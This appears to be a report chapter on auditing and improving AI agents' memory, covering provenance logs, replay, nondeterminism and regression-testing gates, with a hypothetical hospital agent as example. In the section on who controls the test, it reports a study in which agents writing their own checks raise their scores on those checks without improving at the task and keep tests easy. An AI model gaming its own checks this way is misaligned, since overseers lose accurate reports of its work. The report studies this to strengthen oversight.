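Each tip in IBM's system carries the identifier of its source run, which covers one row of this table. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) covers most of the others. Each entry in its memory records an author, a time, a trust level, the earlier entries that may have contributed to it, and hashes of the source data and the prompt. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and any change to the text gives a different code. The author signs the entry cryptographically, so any later change can be detected. A hash can confirm that a given document was the source, but it can't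 recreate the document, so the system still has to keep the text somewhere.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 71 works on recording what agents do. None of the recording systems it reviewed was described as having signatures or any other safeguard against later changes to the log. Without one, an outside auditor has to trust whoever holds the log.

### Finding everything that a bad source affected

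Ouyang and Hou's system records a link between two entries if the earlier one was in the model's prompt when the model wrote the later one. An analyst can follow these links from a mistake back to its cause and forward to its consequences.

Take the hospital's day-surgery patients, whose records moved to a new table in July 2026:

1. Rule 7, written in May, places day-surgery patients in the admissions table.
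2. In August, somebody asks for July's day-surgery count. In run 41 the agent follows rule 7 and reports 290 patients instead of 610. Nobody notices.
3. A model reads run 41 and writes rule 9: "Day surgery halves in July, so do not treat a low figure as an error."
4. In September, the agent loads rule 9 in run 58 and tells a manager that the unit will need fewer nurses next July.

The analyst finds the mistake in run 41 and follows the links back to rule 7. To find what rule 7 affected, the analyst starts a list with that rule and keeps adding items that have at least one source on the list until there are none left to add.

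| Item | Why it is on the list | What the analyst does |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 7 | It is out of date | Replaces it |
| Run 35, a day-surgery count from June | The agent loaded rule 7 | Keeps it, because the rule was still true |
| Run 41, the count for July | The agent loaded rule 7 | Marks it wrong |
| Run 44, a question about penicillin | The agent loaded rule 7 | Keeps it, because the answer did not depend on the table |
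| Rule 9 | A model wrote it from run 41 | Deletes it |
| Run 58, the advice about nurses | The agent loaded rule 9 | Marks it wrong and tells the manager |

Searching the rules for the old table's name would have found rule 7 but missed rule 9, which mentions no table. Deleting all six items would have thrown away two good runs. The damage can also spread outside the memory, as it did with the staffing advice, and restoring an old version of the memory would not correct the manager's plan. Ding and colleagues argue that an agent's outside commitments must remain traceable to the stored state that authorised them.

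The list can also grow until it is useless. If each run loads six rules and each new rule comes from one run, a rule has six possible parents, up to 36 grandparents and up to 216 great-grandparents. In a memory of a few hundred rules, almost every rule may soon descend from almost every other, so one bad source would put most of the memory under review.

Ouyang and Hou therefore also tried having a second model score, from 0 to 1, how strongly each earlier entry influenced the new one. The system ignores links that score below a threshold. A higher threshold leaves developers fewer entries to review, but it can break a long chain and miss distant consequences. In one scripted test, the first link scored 0.9 and each later link scored 0.7 times the one before, so the fifth scored 0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22. A threshold of 0.3 would keep the first four links and lose everything beyond them.

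### Origin and influence

A link shows that a rule was in the agent's prompt, but not that the rule changed what the agent did. Wang and colleagues' survey distinguishes links that software records during a run, links that somebody infers afterwards, and links that the agent declares. Software can record that rule 7 was in the prompt of run 41. Somebody has to infer whether the agent would have chosen another table without rule 7, because that version of the run never took place. The agent's own account is the weakest evidence, because the agent can name a source that did not affect the decision and leave out a memory that did.

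Agents don't use many of the memory entries they receive. In *Delivered, Not Used*, Xu, Li and Xu (2026) had a model examine 8,000 recorded runs of coding agents across three memory systems. The model compared each memory entry with what the agent could already see, then followed the agent's later actions. Most entries were irrelevant to the task, and agents left between 51% and 80% of the relevant ones unused, depending on the system. A provenance record would list all these entries, used or not, as possible causes.

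A run's outcome was also a poor guide to how memory had influenced the agent. Agents failed in 23.2% of the runs in which memory had helped them, and succeeded in 5 of the 16 in which it had misled them. But the judge saw only actual runs, so when an action matched a memory, the agent might have taken the same action without it.

A more direct test is to change the memory, as Zhao and colleagues did with ReasoningBank's written lessons. Removing the lessons lowered the success rate on all four groups of website tasks. Replacing their words with strings of symbols such as "%$#&" made almost no difference, and some of the altered versions did slightly better than the originals. Someone with a perfect record of origin would have credited those successes to lessons whose content hardly mattered.

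*MemCredit* (2026), a study of web agents, defines a memory's credit as the difference it makes to the outcome. Let V(C) be the expected outcome when the agent has the material C in its prompt. The credit of a memory m is then

Δ(C) = V(C with m) − V(C).

An item's measured contribution depends on what else is in C. Suppose the hospital agent could receive the rule about dates, an old run that shows a date filter, or both. It answers correctly 50% of the time with neither and 90% of the time with either or both. Adding the rule to an empty prompt raises accuracy by 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, but if the prompt already contains the old run, the gain is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. The old run also adds nothing when the rule is present. A developer who tested each item by removing it alone would conclude that neither mattered, but deleting both would lower accuracy by 40 percentage points.

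The comparison also has to allow for chance. *DriftGuard* (2026), a method for detecting memories that alter an agent's behaviour, starts two copies of the agent from the same saved point with the same tools and random seed. One copy reads the suspect memory, and the other reads a version without the suspect part. The method repeats this three times and takes the majority result.

With only three pairs, a memory can look responsible for an action by chance. Suppose an agent takes some action 30% of the time regardless of what it reads, and the two copies vary independently. The action will appear in the copy with the suspect memory but not in the other in 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of pairs, and this will happen in at least two pairs out of three about 11% of the time. Using the same seed for both copies should reduce these false alarms, at least where the seed controls the model's output.

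### Playing back a run and running it again

Comparisons like these need runs that somebody can restart, and "replay" covers several procedures that differ in what they execute.

| Procedure | Model's responses | Tools' responses | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Read from the log | Read from the log | What happened? |
| Playback | Served from the log | Served from the log | Does the surrounding software behave the same way again? |
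| Controlled re-execution | New from the point of change | From a copy or simulation | What would this change have done? |
| Live rerun | New | New | What does the agent do today? |

*NovaFabric* (2026) records agent runs so they can be inspected and played back. It does not guarantee that a model on someone else's servers will repeat a run exactly, because hosted models change. Its "exact" mode only reports whether a run meets certain conditions for repetition, such as having a seed for every call. A mode that replaces one response and continues from there is still experimental.

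Controlled re-execution is the most useful way to test a lesson. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that logs every call to the model or a tool and saves versions of the agent's files. To return to step 30, for example, the system reads the responses for the earlier steps from the log instead of calling the model or tools again, and restores the files to their state at that point. The run then continues live, so the developer can try a different instruction at step 30 without paying for the first 29 steps again.

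A changed agent soon makes calls that have no reply in the log. In the pneumonia run, the agent sent a query without a date, and the log contains the database's reply, 6,140. With the new rule in its prompt, the agent asks for March 2026 only, and the log has no reply to that query. Supplying the old reply would make a correct query look wrong. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) therefore recommends an explicit rule for handling unmatched calls, and resetting any simulated data between attempts.

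A snapshot, a copy of the database as it stood on the day of the original run, can answer any query the new agent sends. For systems the hospital can't copy, such as a supplier's ordering website, developers can write a simulator that accepts orders and updates its own stock. For actions that must not happen again, they can use a stub, which returns a fixed response. When the agent tries to send an email, the stub returns "sent" without sending anything.

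Each substitute can hide a mistake. A simulator may follow last year's ordering rules. A stub that accepts every email will accept one sent to "Maria" with no email address, which a real email tool would reject. In either case, the replay would pass a run that would fail in practice.

### Why the same agent takes different paths

According to *Chronicle* (2026), a paper on tests built from recorded runs, rerunning an agent rarely reproduces a failure. Part of the reason is that the environment its tools read from keeps changing. A website gets a new layout, a patient's record gains an entry, or a provider replaces the model behind the same name.

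The model's output also varies, because a language model gives each possible next token a probability and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so in theory the same input should always produce the same output.

In practice, rounding can make the answer depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

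Providers process requests from several users together in batches. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the processor divides up a model's sums differently for batches of different sizes, so the same request can give slightly different results depending on what else the server is doing. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) notes that even tiny differences can change the chosen token when the top two are almost equally probable. The model then generates every later token from a different text.

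Developers who control the hardware can remove much of this variation. According to *DiFR* (2025), suitable software gives identical results regardless of the batch, as long as the model, software and device stay the same. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports that a local model repeated its runs exactly when it handled one request at a time with a fixed seed. For hosted models, the paper measures how often the replayed actions match the originals.

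The effect on agents is large. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on 500 software bugs, repeating each setup ten times. The share of bugs that an agent fixed differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst repetition. Setting the temperature to zero delayed the first difference between two runs, in one case from about the 5th token to about the 56th, but did not reduce the spread.

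In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model produced the same 93 tokens and then wrote "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. After writing "Let me search", it searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while in the other run it searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

Some of the variation is harmless. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six models 19 office tasks ten times each, with simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same input. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity between runs averaged 0.87 for the order of tool calls and 0.69 for the details within them. Variation in the details, such as the wording of a search, had no clear relation to success. However, setups that were consistent in their choice and order of tools produced correct results 90% of the time, compared with 61% for the others,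 though harder tasks could cause both inconsistency and failure.

Yagubyan also found that 60% of first differences between runs appeared in the first two steps, and suggested monitoring only those steps. But most of these tasks took only two or three calls, so runs had little chance to diverge later.

Small differences add up over a long run. If each step has a 99% chance of repeating, given that all the earlier ones did, the chance that a run of 50 steps repeats exactly is

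0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61.

For 200 steps, it falls to 13%. To have a 95% chance of repeating all 50 steps, the agent would need to repeat each one about 99.9% of the time.

Suppose the hospital adds a rule, reruns a failed question and gets the right answer. If the agent would have answered correctly 40% of the time without the rule, that success is weak evidence that the rule helped. Five successes in a row would be much stronger evidence, since the agent would get five in a row only about 1% of the time without the rule.

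### Building the agent on its log

Recording every response avoids this variation for past runs. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, a system built around such a record. Its log is an ordered list of events, and the software may add events but never change old ones. The log gives each event's identifier, type, content and time, the person or component that produced it, and the earlier event that triggered it, if there was one.

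ActiveGraph computes everything else from the log. If G₀ is the empty starting state and eₙ is the nth event, then

Gₙ = apply(Gₙ₋₁, eₙ).

In a hospital memory built this way, writing rule 7 would be one event and replacing it in September would be another. The software would apply every event up to the day of run 41 to show which rules the agent had that day, so an analyst would not need a saved copy of the memory.

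When the agent calls a model, ActiveGraph stores the response under a hash of the entire request. During replay, it looks up that hash and returns the stored response without calling the model. In strict mode, it also compares the new events with the old ones and stops at the first difference. This exposes code that behaves differently on replay, such as code that reads the current time from the computer's clock instead of the log.

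Nakajima's example program, which researches three companies for an investor, produced 671 events, including 103 model calls and 48 tool calls. A reader can trace a statement about one company's revenue back to its source document and the model request that produced it. The demonstration uses prepared responses, so getting the same log twice shows that playback works, but not that a live agent would produce the same log again. The log also records what triggered each event, but this doesn't establish influence as the removal tests define it, because it doesn't show which parts of the prompt affected the model.

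The software can also fork a run, which means copying its history up to a chosen event and continuing differently from there. If a developer changes one setting at step 150 of a 200-step run, the first 149 steps don't have to run again because their responses are in the log. Forking saves less for most lessons from memory, because an agent usually loads its rules at the start. A new rule changes the first request, so its hash no longer matches the one in the log and the software has to rerun nearly everything.

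ActiveGraph also has to replay a log from the beginning, which becomes slow for very long histories. Replaying the record of a sent email does not unsend it. Nakajima did not test whether agents perform better on ActiveGraph, though a follow-up, *Regimes* (2026), uses the system for an improvement loop that logs each diagnosis, test and decision. *L3M* (2026) describes another agent whose only memory of its sessions is its log. The agent saves each decision before acting on it so that it can recover from an interruption.

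### Using a recording as a guide

*Get Experience from Practice* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentRR, short for Agent Record & Replay. Here "replay" means that a later run follows a proven procedure even when its details differ, rather than playing back the earlier run exactly. In this report's terms, this is experience replay with strict limits on what the agent may do.

The system first records a person or an agent doing the task, including each action and the relevant state of the screen. It then summarises one or more recordings at different levels of detail. A low-level summary is a script of exact clicks or commands, with blanks for values such as names and dates. A high-level summary is a plan in ordinary language. Finally, the agent uses the script if the website still looks the same and follows the plan if the website has changed. Following a plan takes a more capable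 model, because the model has to work out the individual actions.

Each summary comes with check functions, tests that the system applies during the new run. They can block a payment that the user has not confirmed, require one form field to be filled in before another, or limit how often an action repeats. The checks may be code or a description that a small model applies. Feng and colleagues want people to audit them because the safety of the whole process depends on them.

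In their example, a user records filling in an online form twice, in two different orders, and the system later completes new forms from a description. The check function stops the agent from entering a date after a gate number because the user hadn't done so in either recording, even though the website would have allowed it. With only two recordings, the system can't distinguish a forbidden order from one the user didn't happen to try, so checks like this will also block some harmless actions.

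Feng and colleagues say that OpenAI's web agent spent about three minutes on the form without finishing it, but they give no success rates for AgentRR over a set of tasks. They acknowledge that the recording tools still fail on websites with changing elements. *Good to Go* (2026) applies a similar idea to tasks that recur on a schedule. Its system records one run, replaces the values that will change with variables, and then repeats the steps without calling a model.

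A recorded procedure of this kind is easy to inspect and likely to work the same way each time, but it doesn't reproduce the original run. To find out why the agent gave a wrong answer in May, the hospital would still need the log from May, because a script for giving better answers in June wouldn't explain the error.

### Storage, privacy and wrong explanations

Complete text logs take up fairly little space. Suppose a run makes 50 model calls and its prompt grows steadily to 100,000 tokens. Each call resends all the earlier text, so the run sends about 2.5 million tokens in total. At four characters per token, saving every prompt in full takes about 10 megabytes, but saving only the new text at each step takes about 0.4 megabytes. At a thousand runs a day, that is about 10 gigabytes a day or 0.4 gigabytes.

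Copies of a large database cost far more. The hospital could save dated changes instead of a full copy every night, or keep complete records only for runs that a stored rule cites. Under the second policy, the system may discard the runs a rule influenced before anyone suspects the rule.

Privacy is a harder problem, since an exact log of the hospital agent's work is a second copy of its patients' records. If a patient's data must be deleted, the hospital has to remove it from the database, the log, the snapshots and any rule that repeats it. Replacing names with codes reduces the exposure but changes the run. If the agent confused two patients with the same surname, giving them different codes could make the mistake disappear on replay.

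Ouyang and Hou's system keeps the history of a deleted entry and adds a marker that identifies the entry and gives the reason for removing it, so nobody can quietly delete an inconvenient record. The log that proves an entry existed contains hashes instead of text, so a hospital could presumably erase a patient's data and keep that proof. An analyst could then still trace a rule to run 12 but could not replay the run.

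Even a complete, signed log can contain a wrong explanation. After the pneumonia question, the model might write that the count was too high because it included readmissions, and store the rule "Count each patient once." Someone who traced the rule to its source would find the run, the analyst's verdict and the model's reasoning all recorded accurately. But as Wang and colleagues' survey points out, the reasoning a model produces does not by itself show what determined its answer.

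Re-execution can test such an explanation by changing only the supposed cause. The hospital restores the database from the day of the question and runs two altered versions of the agent's original query. Counting each patient once lowers the answer from 6,140 to 5,480. Adding the date lowers it to 58.

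## Testing a lesson before later runs inherit it

The altered queries showed that the missing date caused the wrong pneumonia count, but not every rule about dates is safe to keep. "Always filter by date" would also correct the count, yet it could make the agent miss the penicillin reaction. That would be a regression, a failure on a case the agent handled correctly before a change.

Regression testing means putting the new rule in memory and running the agent again on questions it has already answered correctly. An acceptance gate uses the results to decide whether later runs inherit the rule. Feizi (2026), in *Continual Learning for AI Agents*, treats this as an optimisation problem. (Feizi founded a company that sells this kind of testing.) If A is the current agent, A′ the changed one and S the score on a test, the developer looks for the change that will

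maximise S(A′, E_new)
subject to S(A′, Eᵢ) ≥ S(A, Eᵢ) for every earlier test Eᵢ.

For the hospital, E_new is the pneumonia question, and the earlier tests include the one about penicillin.

### How a repair breaks something else

Often the new rule applies too widely. Nakajima's Regimes is a program that edits the instructions of a model answering questions about long chat histories. For questions that the benchmark labels "knowledge update", it once added a rule to use the most recent value whenever a fact had changed. One question with that label asked how many times the user had worn a new pair of Converse shoes. The answer was six, which the model had to add up from several conversations. The model had answered correctly before the edit but got it wrong afterwards.

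A stored entry can also do damage when its advice is sound. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026), an agent stored the answer to a question about a Lady Gaga remix album, with a warning to reuse it only for an identical question. The system later retrieved the entry for a question about a South Korean group's debut album because both contained the word "album". This changed how the system selected source paragraphs, and it left out the one that said who had formed the group. The agent still named the right company but cited the wrong evidence. On 100 test questions, adding this entry lowered the average score from 54.55% to 48.00%. Scores fell on thirteen questions and rose on none.

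An average can hide such losses when other cases improve. In *SAGE*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied agents that keep any edit that raises the average score on a set of validation tasks. Across five benchmarks and four models, the accepted edits broke between 2.4% and 45.6% of the tasks the agents had already solved. A gate therefore needs to compare each case's result before and after the change.

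Some gates run no cases. In *A Wrong Turn Does Not Ruin the Journey* (2026), a model compares the old and new text of a skill and rejects edits that delete or weaken useful rules without good reason. This check takes little compute, and it might well block an edit that replaces a careful rule about dates with "Always filter by date". It would probably have approved the Lady Gaga entry, because nothing in the text was wrong.

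### How GRASP tests a proposed change

Moll, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *GRASP*, describe a gate that runs the cases. Their agent has a library of at most ten skills. Each skill states when it applies and what to do, with an example and sometimes a final check. The library changes as follows:

1. The agent attempts a batch of 48 training tasks with its current skills.
2. A model labels each failure by its cause and groups failures with the same label. The label has to suggest a remedy, so "date filter omitted" is acceptable and "wrong answer" is not.
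3. The model proposes up to four edits, starting with the largest group. Each edit adds, changes or removes one skill. If the library is full, adding a skill means removing another.
4. The system assembles a probe of up to 36 tasks from earlier batches. The agent originally failed half of them and passed the other half.
5. The agent runs the probe with its current skills. F₀ is the number of former failures that now pass, and R₀ is the number of former passes that now fail.
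6. The agent runs the same probe with each proposed edit c, which gives F(c) and R(c).
7. An edit qualifies only if

(F(c) − F₀) − (R(c) − R₀) > 0 and R(c) ≤ R₀.

The system applies the qualifying edit with the highest score. If none qualifies, the library stays unchanged. If some cases that used to pass still fail with the chosen edit, the model tries to narrow it, and the narrower version replaces the original edit only if it scores higher.

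Even without the edit, the agent may now solve some tasks it once failed, because its skills have changed or because results vary by chance. Without step 5, the edit would get credit for those successes.

Suppose the hospital's probe has 18 former failures and 18 former passes, with F₀ = 3 and R₀ = 2. Three rules are up for testing:

| Proposed rule | F | R | Net gain | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
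| "Always filter by date" | 9 | 4 | (9 − 3) − (4 − 2) = 4 | Rejected, since 4 > 2 |
| "If the question names a period, filter by date" | 7 | 2 | (7 − 3) − (2 − 2) = 4 | Accepted |
| "Check the dates" | 4 | 2 | (4 − 3) − (2 − 2) = 1 | Qualifies on its own |

The first two rules have the same net gain, and only the limit on regressions separates them. The third would enter the library if no better rule were available, but its margin of one task could easily be due to chance.

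How easily a useless rule qualifies depends on how much the results vary. In a pessimistic case, the rule has no effect, each former failure passes with probability 3/18, and each former pass fails with probability 2/18, all independently. With the baseline fixed at F₀ = 3 and R₀ = 2, the rule would qualify about 36% of the time and reach a net gain of 4 about 4% of the time. Testing four useless rules raises the chance that at least one qualifies to about 83%, and the chance that at least one gains 4 to about 16%. Useless rules should qualify less often with real agents, because many tasks come out the same way every time. In GRASP's main experiment, the median accepted edit cleared the threshold by three tasks.

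The limit on regressions also has a loophole, because it compares only totals. If the current agent fails two previously passed questions and the changed agent fails two different ones, R is 2 for both and the edit can still qualify, even if one of the new failures is the penicillin question. The hospital could close the loophole by listing the questions that no change may break and checking each one separately.

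### What the gate contributed

MedAgentBench tests agents on a simulated hospital records server, where they look up results and place orders. With GRASP, the open model gpt-oss-120b improved from 40.6% to 88.8% on 64 test tasks kept out of training. Four other models gained between 17.2 and 40.3 points. On a second version of the benchmark, gpt-oss-120b gained less, rising from 61.1% to 76.9%, and GPT-4.1 did not improve, scoring 70.5% without skills and 70.3% with them.

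Moll and colleagues then removed parts of the method, repeating each version three times with gpt-oss-120b.

| Version | Test tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Full method | 88.8% |
| No limit on regressions | 81.8% |
| Edits scored on former failures only | 80.2% |
| Skills added but never changed or removed | 80.2% |
| Probe run as usual, but edit chosen at random | 67.2% |
| No gate, four proposals per batch | 63.5% |
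| No gate, one proposal per batch | 40.1% |

With one untested proposal per batch, the agent did no better than it had with no skills. Running the probe but ignoring its results helped little, so the extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain. The benefit of the regression limit is less certain, because a seven-point difference is modest when the full method's score had a standard deviation of 5.8 points.

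A gate might help any learning method, so the team added theirs to five rival methods, handling one proposal at a time. Two of these methods collect correction notes, one after each failure and the other after each batch. ExpeL keeps a scored list of rules, SkillX extracts skills from successful runs, and Evo-MedAgent stores past cases along with general lessons. "Familiar" tasks are unseen examples of the kinds used in training, and "new" tasks belong to two kinds that training left out.

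| Method | Familiar: no gate | Familiar: gate | New: no gate | New: gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes after each failure | 41.2% | 45.6% | 16.7% | 17.3% |
| Notes after each batch | 34.4% | 49.4% | 13.0% | 13.7% |
| ExpeL | 49.1% | 52.2% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| SkillX | 53.1% | 57.5% | 21.3% | 20.0% |
| Evo-MedAgent | 67.8% | 69.4% | 31.3% | 30.7% |
| GRASP, one proposal | 40.1% | 73.4% | 27.2% | 50.9% |

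All five rivals improved on familiar tasks, but their average change on new kinds of task was almost zero. Moll and colleagues conclude that a gate produces general lessons only when it controls a small library whose entries the system can change and remove. That makes sense, because a gate on a growing collection of notes can keep out a bad one but can't narrow the scope of one already stored.

ExpeL doesn't fit this explanation well. Its list holds at most 20 rules, and the model can edit or remove them, yet the gate did not improve its score on new tasks. GRASP also groups failures by cause and gives every skill a trigger and an example, and any of these differences could matter. The experiment, which used one model on one benchmark, supports small, editable libraries as part of a method that worked, but it doesn't show that size and editing made the method work.

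Testing took most of the computation. Each batch needed about

36 tasks × 4.68 versions of the library × 2.44 model calls per task ≈ 411 calls,

where the 4.68 versions are the current library and an average of 3.68 proposals. With everything else included, a batch took 534 calls, compared with 145 for simply writing notes. Some of this cost comes back later. GRASP's finished libraries averaged five skills and about 5,600 tokens, while four of the five rivals gave the agent between 34,500 and 53,100 tokens of stored material. A larger probe did not help either: final accuracy was 82.3% with 16 probe tasks, 88.8% with 36 and 86.5% with 72.

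### When a gain shrinks on held-out cases

A rule written to repair certain questions will usually do well on those questions. Held-out cases, which played no part in writing the rule, give a fairer estimate. Regimes, which runs on Nakajima's event log, applies four gates in order:

1. A static check inspects the edit without running it. For example, an edit to the instructions may add at most 2,000 characters.
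2. A trial in an isolated environment shows whether the edit crashes.
3. The agent answers 50 development questions, from whose failures the edit was written. The targeted kind of failure has to become rarer, and overall accuracy must not fall.
4. The agent answers 100 held-out questions with and without the edit. Accuracy must not fall.

In an early run, accuracy rose by 0.18 on the development questions, from 0.70 to 0.88, but by only 0.04 on held-out questions. The held-out questions showed that the first estimate was inflated, but the program still accepted the whole edit, including wording about weddings and sale prices that suited particular questions. The gate therefore did not keep the overfitted part out, although Nakajima credits it with doing so.

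Nakajima then repeated the process on five other divisions of the same 500 questions.

| Split | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Answers fixed | Answers broken | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 10 | 2 | 0.039 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 8 | 2 | 0.109 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 7 | 2 | 0.180 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 11 | 1 | 0.006 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 7 | 6 | 1.000 |

The p-value is the chance of a result at least this lopsided if every changed answer were equally likely to be a fix or a break. Four splits gained between 0.05 and 0.10, and two of those gains are individually significant at the usual 0.05 level. Only the fourth stays significant after a correction for five tests, and even its p-value does not account for the program having consulted the same 100 questions for each of four accepted edits.

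In the fifth split, the agent already answered 88% of the development questions correctly, which left six failures to learn from. The program still accepted six edits, five of them to the instructions. Those five had gains of 0.01, 0.07, 0.09, 0.00 and 0.01 when they were accepted. The last two broke about as many answers as they fixed, and the final agent was barely better than the original. They passed the fourth gate because it accepted any edit that did not lower accuracy, and the program had no rule for stopping when the gains leveled off. Nakajima proposes requiring a gain of about 0.02 and stopping at a plateau, but has not tested either change.

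Of the 44 edits across the five splits, 27 failed on the development questions and only two failed on the held-out questions.

### How many cases are enough

Regression tests have the same size problem as safety tests, since a small one can easily miss a rare failure. If a rule breaks a share r of the questions that the agent used to get right, a random sample of n such questions shows no failures with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. The largest r that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time is

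r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Eighteen clean passes, one for each item in half of GRASP's probe, rule out only regression rates above about 15.3% at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 5% or more takes 59 clean passes, and 1% or more takes 299. If the hospital's agent gets 1,000 questions a week right, a 1% regression rate means ten new wrong answers every week.

The formula assumes that the test questions are a random sample of what staff ask. Random samples easily miss rare questions that matter. If one question in 500 is about allergies, a random set of 299 has about a 55% chance of containing none of them. The hospital needs test questions chosen for their importance as well as questions chosen at random. The safety test should also have its own pass mark, separate from the score on ordinary questions.

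Running each case several times helps detect failures that occur in only some runs. *EvoMoSkill* (2026) audited 27 accepted edits to an agent's skills for household tasks. None caused a regression that held up across repeated trials, but eight caused one in at least one trial. A single trial could have missed those eight regressions or made them look worse than they were. They may still reflect a real loss of reliability. If a rule turns a question that the agent always answered correctly into one it gets right 80% of the time, a single run misses the change 80% of the time, while ten runs miss it about 11% of the time. Repeated trials can't replace a larger set of questions, because ten runs of 18 questions still cover only 18 questions.

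### How strict the gate should be

One way to demand more evidence is to compare the two versions case by case and ignore the cases where they agree. Wang and colleagues' gate, SAGE, counts the cases an edit fixes and the cases it breaks, then calculates how often coin flips would favour the edit by at least as much. It rejects an edit with five fixes and three breaks, because chance would produce a result at least that good 36% of the time, but accepts one with eight fixes and no breaks, where the probability is 1 in 256. At the 5% level, an edit that breaks nothing needs at least five fixes, so "Check the dates", with one fix, would fail. The gate can also give each broken case more weight than each fixed one. SAGE reduced regressions in 19 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark, and final scores rose by 8.73 points on average.

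A gate can also be too strict to be useful. Gao and colleagues compared gates over 30 rounds of proposed changes on three benchmarks. Two older statistical gates limited the chance of accepting even one bad change in the whole process. One never accepted a change, and the other accepted three across all the runs. Gao and colleagues' gate instead limits the expected share of accepted changes that are bad. It starts each proposal with an evidence score of 1, multiplies the score by a factor above 1 when the changed agent wins a case and below 1 when it loses, and accepts the change if the score reaches 1/α. If α is 0.05, the score has to reach 20. A smaller α means more evidence is needed, and a language model helps set α by judging which proposals look promising.

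When the gate accepted any change with a higher score, 45.59% of accepted changes did not improve performance on separate test questions. With the new gate, the figure was 2.78%. The formal guarantee is much weaker. In these settings, it ensures only that, on average, no more than 30% of accepted changes will lower performance by ten points or more.

The stricter gate made much less difference to the agents' final performance. Averaged over the six combinations of model and benchmark, agents gained 24.8 points with the stricter gate and 23.6 with the simple one. Evidently, good changes can outweigh many bad ones. The hospital may still prefer the stricter gate because its analyst assumes that evidence supports each accepted rule. A bad rule can also produce misleading runs long before its effect is visible in an average.

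### Why a test wears out

Each time a developer uses a test to choose between rules, a good score on that test becomes slightly weaker evidence that a rule works. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, distinguish three reasons. First, choosing the best of several candidates favours rules that scored well by luck. Second, testing over many rounds makes it more likely that a useless rule will pass by chance. If each useless rule has a 5% chance of passing, at least one of 20 will pass about 64% of the time. Third, later rules depend on earlier results. Once the agent learns that it failed the penicillin question, it can write a rule that suits only that question, and its answer then no longer shows how it handles allergies in general.

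Gao and colleagues used the same 20 questions both to write changes to an agent and to decide which changes to keep. After ten rounds, the agent's score on those questions had risen by 24.44 points. On separate questions, the gain peaked at 5.06 points after the first round, and by the tenth the agent scored 2.15 points lower than at the start. *RRSI* (2026) describes the same risk of overfitting for repeated edits to the software and instructions around a model.

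Sun and colleagues address this by telling the proposer only whether each change passed, without scores or results for individual cases. Ten accept-or-reject decisions have at most 1,024 possible outcomes, so a gate can set a threshold strict enough to allow for all of them. In their experiment, a small language model proposed changes to a program that classifies forest types. Up to 20.7% of the changes accepted by other gates were no real improvement, compared with none of those accepted by this method.

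The method needs a large test set. The experiment used either 2,000 or 10,000 cases, and a hospital would struggle to collect that many questions with checked answers. Sun and colleagues also note that reusing benchmarks often causes less overfitting in practice than worst-case theory predicts. This is somewhat reassuring for a team that reuses a test a few times, but the 20-question experiment shows that a small set can become unreliable within ten rounds.

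The simpler remedy is to test on fresh cases. The hospital could keep one collection of known problems, such as the pneumonia and penicillin questions, and let the agent see its full results on them. It could keep a second collection of recent questions that the agent has never seen and use it only for final decisions. As repeated use makes those questions less useful as a test, the hospital could move them to the first collection and replace them with new ones.

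The first collection then keeps growing, and rerunning all of it for every proposed rule becomes expensive. Feizi asks for a method whose cost grows more slowly than the number of earlier tests, but does not supply one. Testing only the questions that a rule seems to concern would save money, but it would have missed the Lady Gaga entry's effect on the question about the South Korean group. Also testing a random sample of the rest can catch some of these unexpected effects.

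### Who controls the test

An agent that writes both its own lessons and the tests for them is likely to test what it already has in mind. After storing "Always filter by date", the hospital agent might write ten questions about monthly admissions, pass them all, and never test a question about allergies. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) reports that agents that write their own checks can improve their results on those checks without improving at the task. It also reports that weaker agents often overwrote useful strategies while keeping their tests easy.

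The hospital should therefore keep the final questions, the correct answers, the scoring and the pass mark where the agent cannot change them. It must also hide the final questions from the agent, which could otherwise store the answers. Nakajima similarly prevents the improvement program from rewriting the categories used to diagnose failures. In GRASP, the model that writes skills sees the expected answers to training tasks, so Moll and colleagues searched all 106 learned libraries for answers to the test tasks and found none in the rules themselves. The agent can still suggest new test cases, as long as somebody else decides whether to add them and what the right answer is.

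### Releasing a rule in stages

Even a good test misses some regressions, so the hospital can limit the harm by releasing a rule gradually. Feizi's company proposes each change for a person to review instead of applying it automatically. At the hospital, the analyst could see the new wording next to the old, along with every test question whose answer changed from right to wrong or the reverse.

The next stage could be a silent trial, in which the agent keeps answering with its old memory while a copy with the new rule answers the same questions without users seeing its answers. If the rule changes 3% of 1,000 answers a week, the analyst has 30 pairs to compare. The analyst can find real regressions this way without exposing anyone to them, but only if the copy can't change records or send messages. The comparison also misses errors that both versions share.

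After that, the agent could use the rule for 5% of the 1,000 real questions it gets each week, or 50 questions. A rule that causes wrong answers to 1% of questions has a 39% chance of causing at least one in the first week, and testing it on 300 questions would take six weeks. Somebody also has to check the answers, since users may not complain about a wrong count that looks plausible.

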